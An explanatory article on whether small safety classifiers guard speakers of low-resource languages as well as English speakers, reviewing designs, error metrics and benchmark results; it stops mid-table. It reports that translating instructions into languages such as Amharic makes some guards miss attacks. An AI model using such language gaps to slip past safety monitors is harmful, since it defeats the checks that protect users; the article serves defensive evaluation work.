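# Do small safety classifiers protect speakers of low-resource languages equally?

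## What do small safety classifiers do, and what would equal protection mean?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a model that labels text as safe or harmful. Companies that run chatbots use a separate classifier to catch requests for weapons instructions, encouragement of self-harm and other material that their rules forbid. The surrounding software uses the classifier's label to pass a message on or block it.

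A small safety classifier has roughly 0.2 to 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and a mid-sized one has 7 to 12 billion. Developers build and test most classifiers in English and a limited set of other widely written languages, but chatbots receive messages in many more. It is therefore unclear whether someone writing in Amharic gets the same protection as someone writing in English, and whether using a small classifier widens any gap.

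In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied guards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as e-mail or a bank's payment system. They took 1,220 recorded steps with known labels and translated only the user's instruction into five languages, keeping everything else identical byte for byte. Any change in a guard's verdict beyond its ordinary noise therefore came from the language. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the average rate of changed verdicts above that noise rose from 1.5 percentage points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. Open guards of 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps after translation, whereas every statistically significant increase in missed attacks occurred in a guard below 10 billion. These results are a reason to test ordinary safety classifiers,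 but they don't show whether those classifiers have the same problem, because a few guards accounted for the missed attacks and judging an agent's action is a different task from judging a message.

### Position and design

An operator can put the classifier in front of the chatbot, behind it, or both. In front, it checks the user's prompts, and flagged prompts never reach the chatbot. Behind, it checks the chatbot's reply, usually together with the prompt, because a reply such as "about forty tablets" cannot be judged without the question. Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, can check either the prompt alone or the prompt with the response (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*). A classifier can also check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that labels each token (a word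 or a piece of one) as it appears, so that the software can stop a reply halfway.

The choice between checking prompts and checking replies reflects an attitude to risk. The Qwen Team contrast a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets borderline prompts through, expecting the chatbot to answer them safely, with a "prevent-at-source" approach, which blocks them at once. The choice also affects the language the classifier has to process. Prompts can include slang, misspellings and two languages in one sentence, while the chatbot's replies are likely to be tidier and may even be in English.

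Two designs are common. A generative guard model is a language model further trained to write its verdict as text. Qwen3Guard's generative version takes a task description, the safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and outputs one line with the verdict and another with the category. Llama Guard works in much the same way, and its answers are so short that it needs only 20 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

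The other design is an encoder with a classification head. The encoder converts a whole text into a list of numbers in one pass, and the head, a small extra layer, converts those numbers into a score for "safe" and a score for "harmful". *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) adds a single-layer head to XLM-R, an encoder trained on text in 100 languages, and uses versions with 279 million and 560 million parameters.

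In practice, encoders and generative guards differ mostly in speed and flexibility. An encoder produces its score in one step, while a generative guard produces its answer token by token. An operator can change a generative guard's policy by editing its instructions, though a model trained on one policy may follow another poorly. An encoder like CREST takes no instructions, so changing its policy requires retraining. The two designs can overlap, as in Qwen3Guard's streaming version, which attaches classification heads to a generative model. Both designs get most of their ability in a language from the underlying model, which learned the language before any safety training.

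Operators choose small classifiers because a classifier runs on every message, often twice per exchange, so its cost grows with traffic and users wait for it each time. A classifier that fits on the device also works without a connection and keeps private messages off the company's servers, which is why Bansal and Mishra have smartphones, laptops and in-car systems in mind. Memory is the tightest limit on these devices, and Fedorov and colleagues compressed a version of Llama Guard 3 to 440 megabytes so that it would run on an ordinary Android phone. They also warn that performance varies with model size and language, and advise developers to use the 8-billion-parameter version where their resources allow. The concern about size is called capacity dilution, meaning that a model of fixed size has less room for each language as it serves more of them.

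### Low-resource languages and claims of support

A low-resource language is one with little text and few labelled examples to train on, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), the source of the usual classification, sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text they have, measured in Wikipedia pages, and how many labelled datasets they have in two large catalogues. Class 5, the best-resourced, contains seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 contains 2,191 languages with virtually no data of either kind. Swahili and Amharic are in class 2, where there is some labelled data but not much.

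Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch and Somali to show that a language can have many speakers but little data. Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and about 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, which counts the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. On logarithmic scales, the number of speakers accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with around 31 million, and Nigerian Pidgin has ten models for some 85 million speakers. As the researchers point out, these counts measure where developers have spent effort, not how well the models work. They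 still help identify low-resource languages, because those are the languages that lack this effort.

The number of people concerned depends on which languages count as low-resource. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource, and estimates that the low-resource group has about 1.2 billion speakers. The table in Joshi and colleagues adds up to 2.3 billion for the same three classes. Both figures are rough, but the group is very large either way.

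Researchers also disagree on what "low-resource" means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of how papers use the term, found definitions based on four things: social and political conditions, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic knowledge, and the community's say in what developers build for it. For example, Demirkiran and Ernstberger treat Swahili as low-resource, while Bansal and Mishra list it, along with Filipino, among their high-resource training languages. Two papers that report results for "low-resource languages" may therefore have tested quite different sets of languages.

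A maker's list of supported languages also needs careful reading, because a language can be listed for different reasons. The strongest is that the maker trained the classifier on safety examples in that language. A weaker one is that the language appeared only in pretraining, the earlier stage in which the underlying model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. The classifier then has to rely on cross-lingual transfer, which is skill in one language gained from training on another.

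Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. Its generative version was trained on about 1.19 million safety examples, almost half of them in Chinese or English. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists separate shares for eleven more languages and groups the rest together at 5.64%. If those examples were divided evenly among the remaining 106 languages and dialects, each would have about 630. The actual distribution is probably far less even, since the team used machine translation to extend its data to only 15 additional languages. CREST supports 100 languages, but its developers trained it on safety examples in only 13 of them, using translated examples for all but English. The other 87 appeared only in the general text used to train its base model, XLM-R.

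Pretraining data can include a language but contain very little text in it. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R, lists about 5 billion tokens of Dutch, 68 million of Amharic and 5 million of Assamese. Each counts equally as one of the model's hundred languages. Occhini and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for coverage that looks broad in the statistics but serves under-resourced languages poorly in practice.

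### Counting the errors

A classifier can make two kinds of error. It can miss a harmful message, or it can flag a harmless one. Four measures describe how often it does so:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. The rest are misses.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful.
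- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the score that most papers report. On a scale of 0 to 100 it equals 100 × 2C / (2C + W + M), where C is the number of harmful messages caught, W the number of harmless messages wrongly flagged and M the number of misses.

All four depend on the threshold, the suspicion score above which the classifier flags a message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. Qwen3Guard offers a coarse version of this control by labeling some messages "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Using a single threshold for all languages is simplest, but it may not work the same way in each. If a classifier gives lower suspicion scores to everything in one language, including harmful messages, the same threshold will miss more harmful messages in that language.

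The language gap is a classifier's score in English minus its score in another language on comparable items. Its meaning depends heavily on which score is used. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 messages in each of two languages, A and B, and in each language 100 messages are harmful and 900 are harmless.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 30 |
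| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 45 | 13 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Precision | 67% | 84% |
| F1 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

The F1 scores are nearly equal, at about 77. A paper that reported only F1 would show no gap between the languages, even though speakers of B face three times as many misses. F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, so the 32 fewer false alarms in language B offset its 20 additional misses. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on what the messages are about, which F1 does not take into account.

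F1 also depends on how common harmful messages are, and in ordinary traffic they are probably much rarer than one in ten. Suppose the same classifier, with the same error rates, processed 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless messages in each language. It would now wrongly flag 495 messages in A and 143 in B, and the F1 scores would be about 26 and 45. Language B would look much better served, even though the classifier would still miss 30 harmful messages in B and only 10 in A. Recall and false-positive rate do not depend on the proportion of harmful messages, so they are the better starting point for comparing languages.

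### Three meanings of equal protection

Equal protection could mean equal recall, so that a harmful message has the same chance of being caught in every language. This standard fits if the main concern is the person who receives a harmful answer, such as a teenager who asks about suicide methods in Somali. Researchers on fairness in machine learning call this standard equality of opportunity, one of the criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The level of recall matters as well as the difference between languages. A classifier with 70% recall in both languages would meet the standard, and an operator could meet it by making the classifier worse in the language where it performs better.

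Equal protection could also mean an equal false-positive rate. Harmless messages include questions about contraception, news of a bombing and rude jokes between friends. If a classifier blocks these more often in one language, speakers of that language get a less useful product and may give up or switch to English. In the example, speakers of A are worse off on this measure, because the classifier blocks their harmless messages more than three times as often. A classifier that equalizes both rates satisfies what the fairness literature calls equalized odds. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) treats equality of opportunity as less stringent than equalized odds, since it places no condition on false positives.

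The two demands can conflict. An operator could lower the threshold for language B until the classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages there too. If that raises the number of wrongly flagged messages from 13 to about 45, the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages as well in B as in A, and only the threshold was wrong. If it raises the number to 200, the classifier is worse at telling them apart in B. No threshold for B will then match A on both rates, and speakers of B will get more misses, more false alarms or some of each.

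The remaining meaning of equal protection is an equal chance that harm gets through the whole system, not just the classifier. A miss by the classifier does damage only if the chatbot then produces something harmful and no later check stops it. Chatbots also refuse some requests themselves, and in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) treat the variation in these refusals across languages as a separate problem with several possible causes. If a chatbot refuses more reliably in language B than in language A, it could make up for a weak classifier in B, but if it refuses less reliably, it would widen the gap.

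Using two classifiers in series can also multiply the gap between languages. With the recall from the example, 90% in A and 70% in B, a classifier on the prompts lets through 100 of 1,000 harmful requests in A and 300 of 1,000 in B. If the chatbot complies with a fifth of these in either language, it answers 20 in A and 60 in B. A second classifier on the replies, with the same recall, lets through 2 harmful replies in A and 18 in B. The gap grows from threefold to ninefold, although both groups are safer than with one classifier. This arithmetic assumes that the two classifiers err independently. In practice they may miss the same kinds of harmful content, for instance because both come from the same underlying model, and the second would then stop less than these figures suggest.

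Measuring the whole system takes more work because it requires the chatbot as well as the classifier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 chatbots, takes this approach. For each language, it reports how much Llama Guard 3 reduces the rate of harmful replies and increases the rate of needless refusals when it checks the input, the output or both. These figures are changes relative to the chatbot without the classifier, so equal figures need not mean equal safety. A 50% cut leaves 2% of replies harmful in a language that started at 4%, but 5% in one that started at 10%. Needless refusals must also be counted, because a system that refused every request in a language would let no harm through.

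## How large is the gap between languages?

The gap ranges from zero to almost 60 points of F1, depending on the classifier and the test. The guard models in the two main comparisons below all have at least 7 billion parameters, so small size cannot explain the differences between them.

### Toxic language in 40 languages

The comparison with the most languages uses the test set from *RTP-LX* (2024). De Wynter, Watts and colleagues started with 1,000 English prompts, each the opening of a sentence from an older Reddit collection. Half are openly toxic, and the other half look milder but had toxic endings in the original. For each language, a professional translator rewrote the prompts, keeping the intent and replacing American references with local ones where possible. The team then added 50 to 100 new prompts per language. These had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English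 and able to lead to an answer that offends a native speaker. For example, a plain question about the role of a monarch qualifies in Thailand, where criticism of the royal family can have legal consequences.

Three annotators per language rated each prompt for overall toxicity and for seven specific harms, such as insults, violence and microaggressions. Their agreement averaged 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the "correct" label is disputable for some prompts.

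The first version of RTP-LX covered 28 languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for 40 languages, ten individually and the other thirty as one average.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Average of 30 others | English minus the 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 | 59.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 | 56.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 24.2 |
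| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 8.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 44.4 | 42.7 | −5.1 |

NeMoGuard and WildGuard, both trained on English examples, are the best two classifiers in English and the worst two in the thirty other languages. PolyGuard, trained in 17 languages, performs well overall, but its performance varies between languages. Llama Guard 3 performs similarly across languages, but poorly. An operator who chose the classifier with the smallest gap would pick one of the Llama Guards, which would protect speakers of all these languages less well than PolyGuard.

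We can roughly estimate recall from these F1 scores. De Wynter and colleagues note that the vast majority of the corpus is harmful, so a classifier can raise few false alarms. If every prompt were harmful, precision would be 100% and recall would equal F1 / (200 − F1). By that formula, WildGuard catches nearly nine in ten harmful prompts in English, one in ten in Arabic and about a quarter in the thirty other languages. De Wynter and colleagues also ran a fixed list of offensive words over their toxic prompts, and it flagged 24% of them on average. In many languages, WildGuard may therefore catch little more than a word list would.

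Llama Guard's low scores probably have a different cause. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most RTP-LX prompts are sentence fragments for a model to continue, not requests for harmful action, and that the set concentrates on toxic language. Llama Guard 4 follows the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. These include hate speech, weapons and self-harm, but not ordinary swearing or insults, so under its policy the model should let many of these prompts through in any language. The Qwen Team measured F1 scores of 97 and 98 for the same model on two English sets of openly harmful requests. Its similar scores across languages on RTP-LX are therefore weak evidence of how evenly it performs across languages on the material Meta designed it to catch.

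The gap also depends on the operator's settings. The table shows Qwen3Guard in strict mode. In loose mode, which treats "controversial" prompts as safe, the same model scores 74.8 in English and 43.9 in the thirty other languages. That is a drop of 17 points in English and 40 in the other languages, which widens the gap from 8 points to 31. The drop is larger outside English because the model labels a much larger share of harmful prompts "controversial" in those languages. An operator who chose loose mode after testing only in English would miss this larger drop.

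### The same guards on other tests

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran most of these guards in *YuFeng-XGuard* while evaluating their own new guard. On RTP-LX, WildGuard scored 88.8 in English, 20.5 in Arabic and 43.3 in the remaining languages, which is close to the Qwen Team's result. The check is not fully independent, because both teams work at Alibaba. The published averages also imply that the remaining languages were fewer than in the Qwen Team's run, probably 20 to 25. Still, the same pattern appeared in a second run with different software.

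They also tested the guards on the chatbot replies in RTP-LX and on prompts from the PolyGuard benchmark, which consists of harmful and harmless requests machine-translated from English. Each figure below is a language gap, which is the English F1 minus the average F1 for the languages without their own column in that test.

| Guard model | Toxic prompts (RTP-LX) | Translated requests (PolyGuard) | Replies (RTP-LX) |
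|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 46.7 | 27.4 | 13.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.5 | 18.3 | 3.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 10.9 | 3.2 | −1.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.4 | 8.6 | −9.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | −2.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

One test is not enough to measure the gap, because its size depends on the type of text. Llama Guard 4 does not favor English on toxic fragments, but on requests, which suit its policy better, it scores 74.4 in English and 60.8 in the other languages. WildGuard's gap is less than half as large on requests as on toxic fragments, though it remains weak in Arabic, at 52.8. PolyGuard has an advantage on the request test because its training examples and the test items come from the same English source.

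The gaps are mostly smaller on replies than on prompts, which Lin and colleagues do not explain. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the toxic replies in every language, which may have made them more explicit and more alike than the prompts. The smaller gaps suggest that checking replies could protect some speakers better than checking prompts. However, WildGuard still has a large gap on the PolyGuard benchmark's replies, scoring 75.5 in English and 47.7 in Arabic.

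### What the averages hide

Many of the "30 other languages" are not low-resource. The first version of RTP-LX included German, Dutch, Swedish, Polish and Portuguese, none of which has its own column in the Qwen Team's table. Most of its languages are in classes 3 to 5, the better-resourced half of Joshi and colleagues' six-class scheme, and Swahili is the clearest exception. De Wynter and colleagues even use "low-resource" for class 3. Among the ten models they tested, agreement with the human raters fell by up to about 10% from the best-resourced group to the least-resourced one, but that comparison includes hardly any of the languages with the least data.

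For a guard like WildGuard, the average for the thirty languages probably overstates how well it works in some of them. WildGuard scores 80.3 in Spanish and 74.8 in French, and if it does about as well in Portuguese and German, its scores in some of the remaining languages must be far below its average of 37.5.

WildGuard's lowest score, however, is in Arabic, which Joshi and colleagues put in class 5 with English. It also scores poorly in Japanese (53.1), another class 5 language. The amount of text that exists in a language therefore doesn't alone determine how well a guard handles it. PolyGuard scores 84.9 in Arabic, so a guard's training data matters too. Dialect may add to the difficulty, since the Arabic part of RTP-LX includes Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi prompts.

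Scores for individual low-resource languages are rare. *X-Guard* (2025) reports many, but for naming the category of harm, which is harder than only separating safe from unsafe. The scores are micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all categories before calculating F1.

| Language | Micro-F1 for the harm category |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 64.4 |
| Bengali | 62.1 |
| Arabic | 61.3 |
| Bhojpuri | 58.7 |
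| Assamese | 55.3 |
| Aymara | 41.8 |
| Armenian | 36.3 |
| Amharic | 30.0 |
| Bambara | 21.0 |

These nine languages average about 48, but few of them score close to that. Bhojpuri and Assamese have little data of their own but score within 7 points of their close relatives, Hindi and Bengali. Amharic and Bambara have no close relative with so much data, and their scores are less than half of Hindi's. This pattern is consistent with cross-lingual transfer, although differences in the quality of the test items could also produce it.

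Two guards focus on languages that earlier ones neglected. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers eleven languages. One version of the model has an F1 on prompts of 82.1 for all the languages together and 84.1 for Hindi alone, and another has 83.2 and 83.9. The overall score is thus within about 2 points of Hindi's, though an individual language could still do much worse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers 46 languages, including Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali. It holds back 10% of the examples in high-resource languages and up to 70% in the lowest-resource ones, to measure how well the guard generalizes in the languages it has seen least.

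### Rules and dialogues for African countries

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison for low-resource languages. Its task differs from that of RTP-LX. The classifier receives a set of rules and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and must decide whether the chatbot broke the rules.

The source questions came from the Amplify Initiative, a Google-led project in which 155 experts from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda wrote 8,091 difficult questions for chatbots. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. They wrote in seven languages, but Abdullahi and colleagues used only some of the English questions.

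For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a good answer, based on the country, the subject and any sensitive characteristic involved, such as religion or gender. Two other large models then wrote short conversations that started from the question. In one version the chatbot follows the rules, and in the other it breaks at least one.

The violations can be subtle. One question is from a young Nigerian who has heard that pastors are rich and wonders about becoming one. Under the rules, the chatbot must never present pastoral work as a path to quick wealth. In the failing conversation, the chatbot first gives sensible advice about calling and spiritual growth, but later says that founding a ministry can be lucrative. A classifier that checks only for the standard categories of harm would not flag this conversation.

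The team translated the rules and conversations with Google Translate and used a GPT-based method to grade the test set translations. To choose a minimum grade, they asked four native speakers, of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, to review 20 examples each. They then kept only the examples whose rules and conversation both scored above 70 out of 100.

Translations into Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, failed almost completely, with average grades below 1, so the team dropped the language. The Igbo set shrank from 388 examples to 98, mainly because the rules translated badly. The final test has 2,307 examples in ten languages. Filtering keeps the texts that machine translation handles well, and those are probably also easier for classifiers, so the real gap could be larger.

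Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models under three conditions. The first was entirely in English. The second had the conversation in an African language and the rules in English. The third was entirely in the African language. The table gives F1 scores for the eight guard models.

| Guard model | All English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in the African language |
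|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

The guards in the bottom three rows are designed to apply whatever rules the operator supplies. The others rely on categories of harm from their training, which explains much of their weakness in English. NeMoGuard goes from poor to useless, with an F1 of 1.4, which means it catches only about 1% of violations. Even the best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion parameters, loses 19 points when everything is in an African language. None of the models had training examples of this kind in African languages, so all depended on transfer from other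 training data.

PolyGuard again has almost no gap and does slightly better outside English, but its scores are low. The team wrote one compliant and one violating conversation for each question, so about half of the examples should be violations. A classifier that flagged everything would then score 67, and PolyGuard scores below that in all three conditions.

CultureGuard, an Nvidia model for nine languages, none of them African, has an F1 of 67.0 in the third condition. Most models miss more violations in African languages than in English, but Abdullahi and colleagues found that CultureGuard and PolyGuard miss the most in English. If CultureGuard misses fewer violations in African languages and its F1 still falls by 20 points, false alarms must account for the fall. Assuming an even split between violating and compliant conversations, its two F1 scores imply that it flags at least half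 of the compliant ones. Speakers of these languages would find it very hard to use a chatbot behind such a filter.

### Differences among the African languages

Error rates differ substantially between African languages. When everything was in the African language, the average error rate across a selection of models was 24% for Swahili, 32% for Zulu, 42% for Luganda and 44% for Nyanja. Random guessing would give about 50%. When the rules were in English, the rate for Swahili fell to 19%, and Ewe had the highest error rate at 41%. Subject matter had a much smaller effect, at least in English, where error rates ranged from 5.3% for education to 6.5% for politics.

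The figures for the hardest languages are also the least certain. After filtering, the test had 435 examples in Swahili but only 74 in Luganda and 39 in Nyanja. Each Nyanja example accounts for 2.6 percentage points, and the margin of error for a single model in that language is about 16 points either way. The difference between Swahili and Nyanja is probably real, but the order of Nyanja and Luganda could easily be due to chance.

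Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that size acts as a "multilingual safety buffer", because larger models have learned more about more languages. Their own results support this only in part. The best score with everything in an African language, 80.6, does belong to the largest model, DeepSeek-3.1 with 671 billion parameters. Comparing models from the same family gives a mixed picture:

| Model family | Smaller version | Larger version |
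|---|---|---|
| Llama | 69.7 (8B) | 76.5 (70B) |
| Qwen | 71.8 (8B) | 73.3 (32B) |
| gpt-oss | 75.4 (20B) | 64.6 (120B) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 78.3 (20B) | 52.0 (120B) |

The larger version does better in two families and much worse in the other two. The Llama models differ in version (3.1 and 3.3) as well as size. DynaGuard, with 8 billion parameters, scores 75.4, higher than the Qwen model four times its size.

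Abdullahi and colleagues attribute the reversal in gpt-oss-safeguard to intensive safety training, which they think ties a large model too closely to English patterns. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the ordinary gpt-oss model, without this extra training, also scores lower at 120 billion parameters than at 20 billion, by 11 points. With English rules, however, the two sizes of each model score within 4 points of each other, so the larger models seem to have trouble mainly with rules in African languages. The scores alone do not show why. The comparison also includes no model below 7 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether a buffer disappears at the size of small classifiers.

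### The language of the policy

The second and third conditions in UbuntuGuard differ only in the language of the rules. Eleven of the fifteen models did better when the rules were in English, even though the conversation was not. The exceptions were PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, DynaGuard and the smaller Qwen model. Operators who use a guard that follows written instructions have to choose between translating the policy for each market and keeping one English version.

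A team at Mozilla.ai, an AI company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, studied the same choice in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot, and prepared human-checked Farsi translations. One question is about how parents in Iran can legally send money abroad for their child's education. Three chatbots answered all 60 versions, and three guards judged each answer twice, once with an English policy and once with the same policy in Farsi. A team member who is fluent in Farsi and has personal and research experience of migration also scored the answers.

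Such advice can be dangerous even when it sounds helpful. For example, telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy can expose them to persecution or deportation. The policy therefore has to state the danger explicitly, and the guard has to interpret the policy correctly.

Two of the guards scored answers on five-point scales. For these, the team counted how often an answer's score changed by 2 points or more when only the policy's language changed. The third guard, GPT-5-nano with custom instructions, gave a pass or fail, so the team counted how often its verdict changed.

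| Guard | Judgments that changed with the policy's language |
|---|---|
| Glider | 36–53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10–21% |
| FlowJudge | 0–3.3% |

The ranges cover the three chatbots. Glider's figures are alarming because the two policies mean the same thing. Its scores were closer to the human scores when the policy was in English. With the Farsi policy, it also criticized answers for names and terms that weren't in them, and in one case it treated the user as Syrian without evidence.

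An English policy does not always produce better verdicts. When GPT-5-nano judged English answers from the chatbot Mistral Small, it marked 11 of 30 as failing under the English policy and 3 of 30 under the Farsi policy. The human annotator failed none. Part of the variation may be noise. The team averaged three runs for GPT-5-nano but could run Glider and FlowJudge only once each.

FlowJudge was lenient with nearly everything, although it appears more consistent across languages than the other classifiers. The human annotator gave all three chatbots lower scores in Farsi than in English. For Mistral Small, the human average was 4.10 in English and 3.55 in Farsi, on a scale where 5 is fully safe. FlowJudge gave the same answers about 4.5 in English and 4.7 in Farsi, rating the less safe Farsi answers higher. It did the same for GPT-4o. An operator who relied on these scores to monitor a Farsi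 service would miss the drop in safety.

The test used only 30 questions and one human judge, and Farsi has far more text online than most of the languages in UbuntuGuard. Together, the test and the UbuntuGuard results give operators some reason to start with an English policy. They would still need to try both the English policy and a translated one on the guard they intend to use, because some guards do better with the translation.

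## Does making a classifier smaller widen the gap?

In most published comparisons, a smaller version of the same classifier loses more accuracy in other languages than in English. The difference is largest on short toxic prompts and much smaller on chatbot replies. In a few tests, mostly of classifiers trained on every language they were tested in, size hardly affects the gap.

### Comparing like with like

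Besides size, classifiers from different makers differ in base model, training examples and safety policy, any of which can matter more than billions of extra parameters. On the toxic prompts of RTP-LX, Google's ShieldGemma with 27 billion parameters has an average F1 of 58.2 across the thirty languages that the Qwen Team group together, while Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters averages 72.2.

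*To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026), a study of how chatbots spread misinformation, reports another mismatch between size and performance. ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo, much worse than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. A more likely explanation than its size is that ShieldGemma's categories of harm do not include misinformation.

Isolating the effect of size requires comparing larger and smaller versions of one classifier that share their training data and policy, and measuring how much each language loses in the smaller version. If English loses 2 points and Arabic loses 12, the gap between them has widened by 10 points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because each size starts from its own base model. For instance, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 builds on Llama 3.1, while the 1-billion version builds on Llama 3.2.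 Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard come closest to isolating the effect of size.

### Qwen3Guard at three sizes

The Qwen Team released Qwen3Guard in three sizes, with 8, 4 and 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives their strict-mode F1 scores on RTP-LX prompts, taken from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, along with each language's share of the safety training data.

| Language | 8B | 4B | 0.6B | Loss, 8B to 0.6B | Share of training data |
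|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 1.9 | 21.9% |
| French | 90.8 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 3.5 | 3.0% |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 3.6 | 2.7% |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.1 | 4.2 | 4.8% |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 88.4 | 85.2 | 5.4 | 26.6% |
| Italian | 88.0 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 5.5 | 2.7% |
| Russian | 91.9 | 90.7 | 85.7 | 6.2 | 5.4% |
| Indonesian | 75.3 | 73.8 | 68.2 | 7.1 | 5.4% |
| Korean | 86.2 | 85.7 | 77.1 | 9.1 | 9.9% |
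| Arabic | 88.4 | 84.8 | 75.7 | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| Average of 30 others | 83.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 11.7 | – |

Every other language loses more than English when the classifier is made smaller. The gap between English and the thirty other languages grows from 8.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 11.8 at 4 billion and 18.0 at 0.6 billion. Most of the increase comes in the last step, but even between 8 and 4 billion, the other languages lose 4.1 points and English loses only 0.5.

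The gap also widens if we convert the scores into misses with the formula used earlier for WildGuard. From the largest model to the smallest, misses rise from 15 to about 18 in 100 harmful prompts in English, and from about 28 to 44 in 100 in the thirty other languages. That is an increase of roughly a fifth in English and more than half elsewhere, so the difference is not just a result of English starting near the top of the scale.

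A developer who tested only in English would have little reason to avoid the smallest model. Its average F1 across seven English prompt sets is 88.1, compared with 90.0 for the largest model. The difference between the two models is six times as large in the thirty other languages on RTP-LX.

The amount of safety training in a language does not explain which languages lose the most. Korean has more than three times as many safety examples as French, but it loses 9.1 points while French loses 3.5. Chinese has the largest share of safety examples and still loses more than Spanish. What the base model learned about each language before safety training probably matters more, though these scores are not enough to confirm it.

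The average for the thirty languages, which include German and Portuguese, also obscures how widely their losses vary. If half of the thirty lose about 4 points, as Spanish does, the other half must lose about 19 on average.

*YuFeng-XGuard* reports a second run of the same models, with almost the same result. Going from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters lowered Qwen3Guard's score by 1.7 points in English and 11.0 in the languages without their own column. The team's own guard shows a similar pattern. Its 8-billion and 0.6-billion versions both score 87.7 in English, but in the other languages the score falls from 79.8 to 73.5. This comparison isolates the effect of size less well, because the small version was trained by distillation (imitating the outputs of a larger model) and skipped the part of the training that taught the 8-billion version to follow custom policies.

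### A smaller effect on translated requests and replies

The gap widens much less on the machine-translated requests and replies in the PolyGuard benchmark. The table shows how many F1 points Qwen3Guard loses in strict mode when going from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters. The figures for PolyGuard requests come from the run in *YuFeng-XGuard*, and the rest come from the Qwen Team.

| Test | English | Arabic | Average of languages without their own column |
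|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX prompts | 1.9 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| PolyGuard requests | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| PolyGuard replies | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

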